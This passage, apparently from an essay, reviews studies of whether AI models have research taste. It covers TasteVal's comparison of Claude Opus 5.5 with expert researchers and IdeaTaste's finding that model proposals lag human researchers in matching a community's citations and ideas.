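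For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each of eight research problems, and the best human attempt set the standard. Humans and models only designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with less than half the computing time. The estimated factor was 2.3, but it is highly uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that give quick feedback, so a model could try something, see the result and adjust, which a reader deciding whether to believe a finished paper can't do.

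All four studies measure whether a model can tell what works, whereas Collins's claim is about knowing what a community takes seriously. The closest evidence on that is less favorable to models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six models with the work of human researchers in four areas. The models reached about 26% of the human level at citing the literature that the community cited, and 18% at matching its ideas. Experts who did not know which proposals came from models gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. So the models don't seem to have found good directions that people had overlooked.

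Matching a community's citations still doesn't show knowledge of what it believes, because researchers cite papers they distrust and leave out respected ones that don't bear on their work. A direct test would have models sort papers into those that specialists take seriously and those they ignore, but nobody seems to have published one. It would require papers whose reputations specialists agreed on in private but had never written down. Weber's last paper no longer qualifies, because Collins has written about it so often that a model could have learned its reputation from his accounts.
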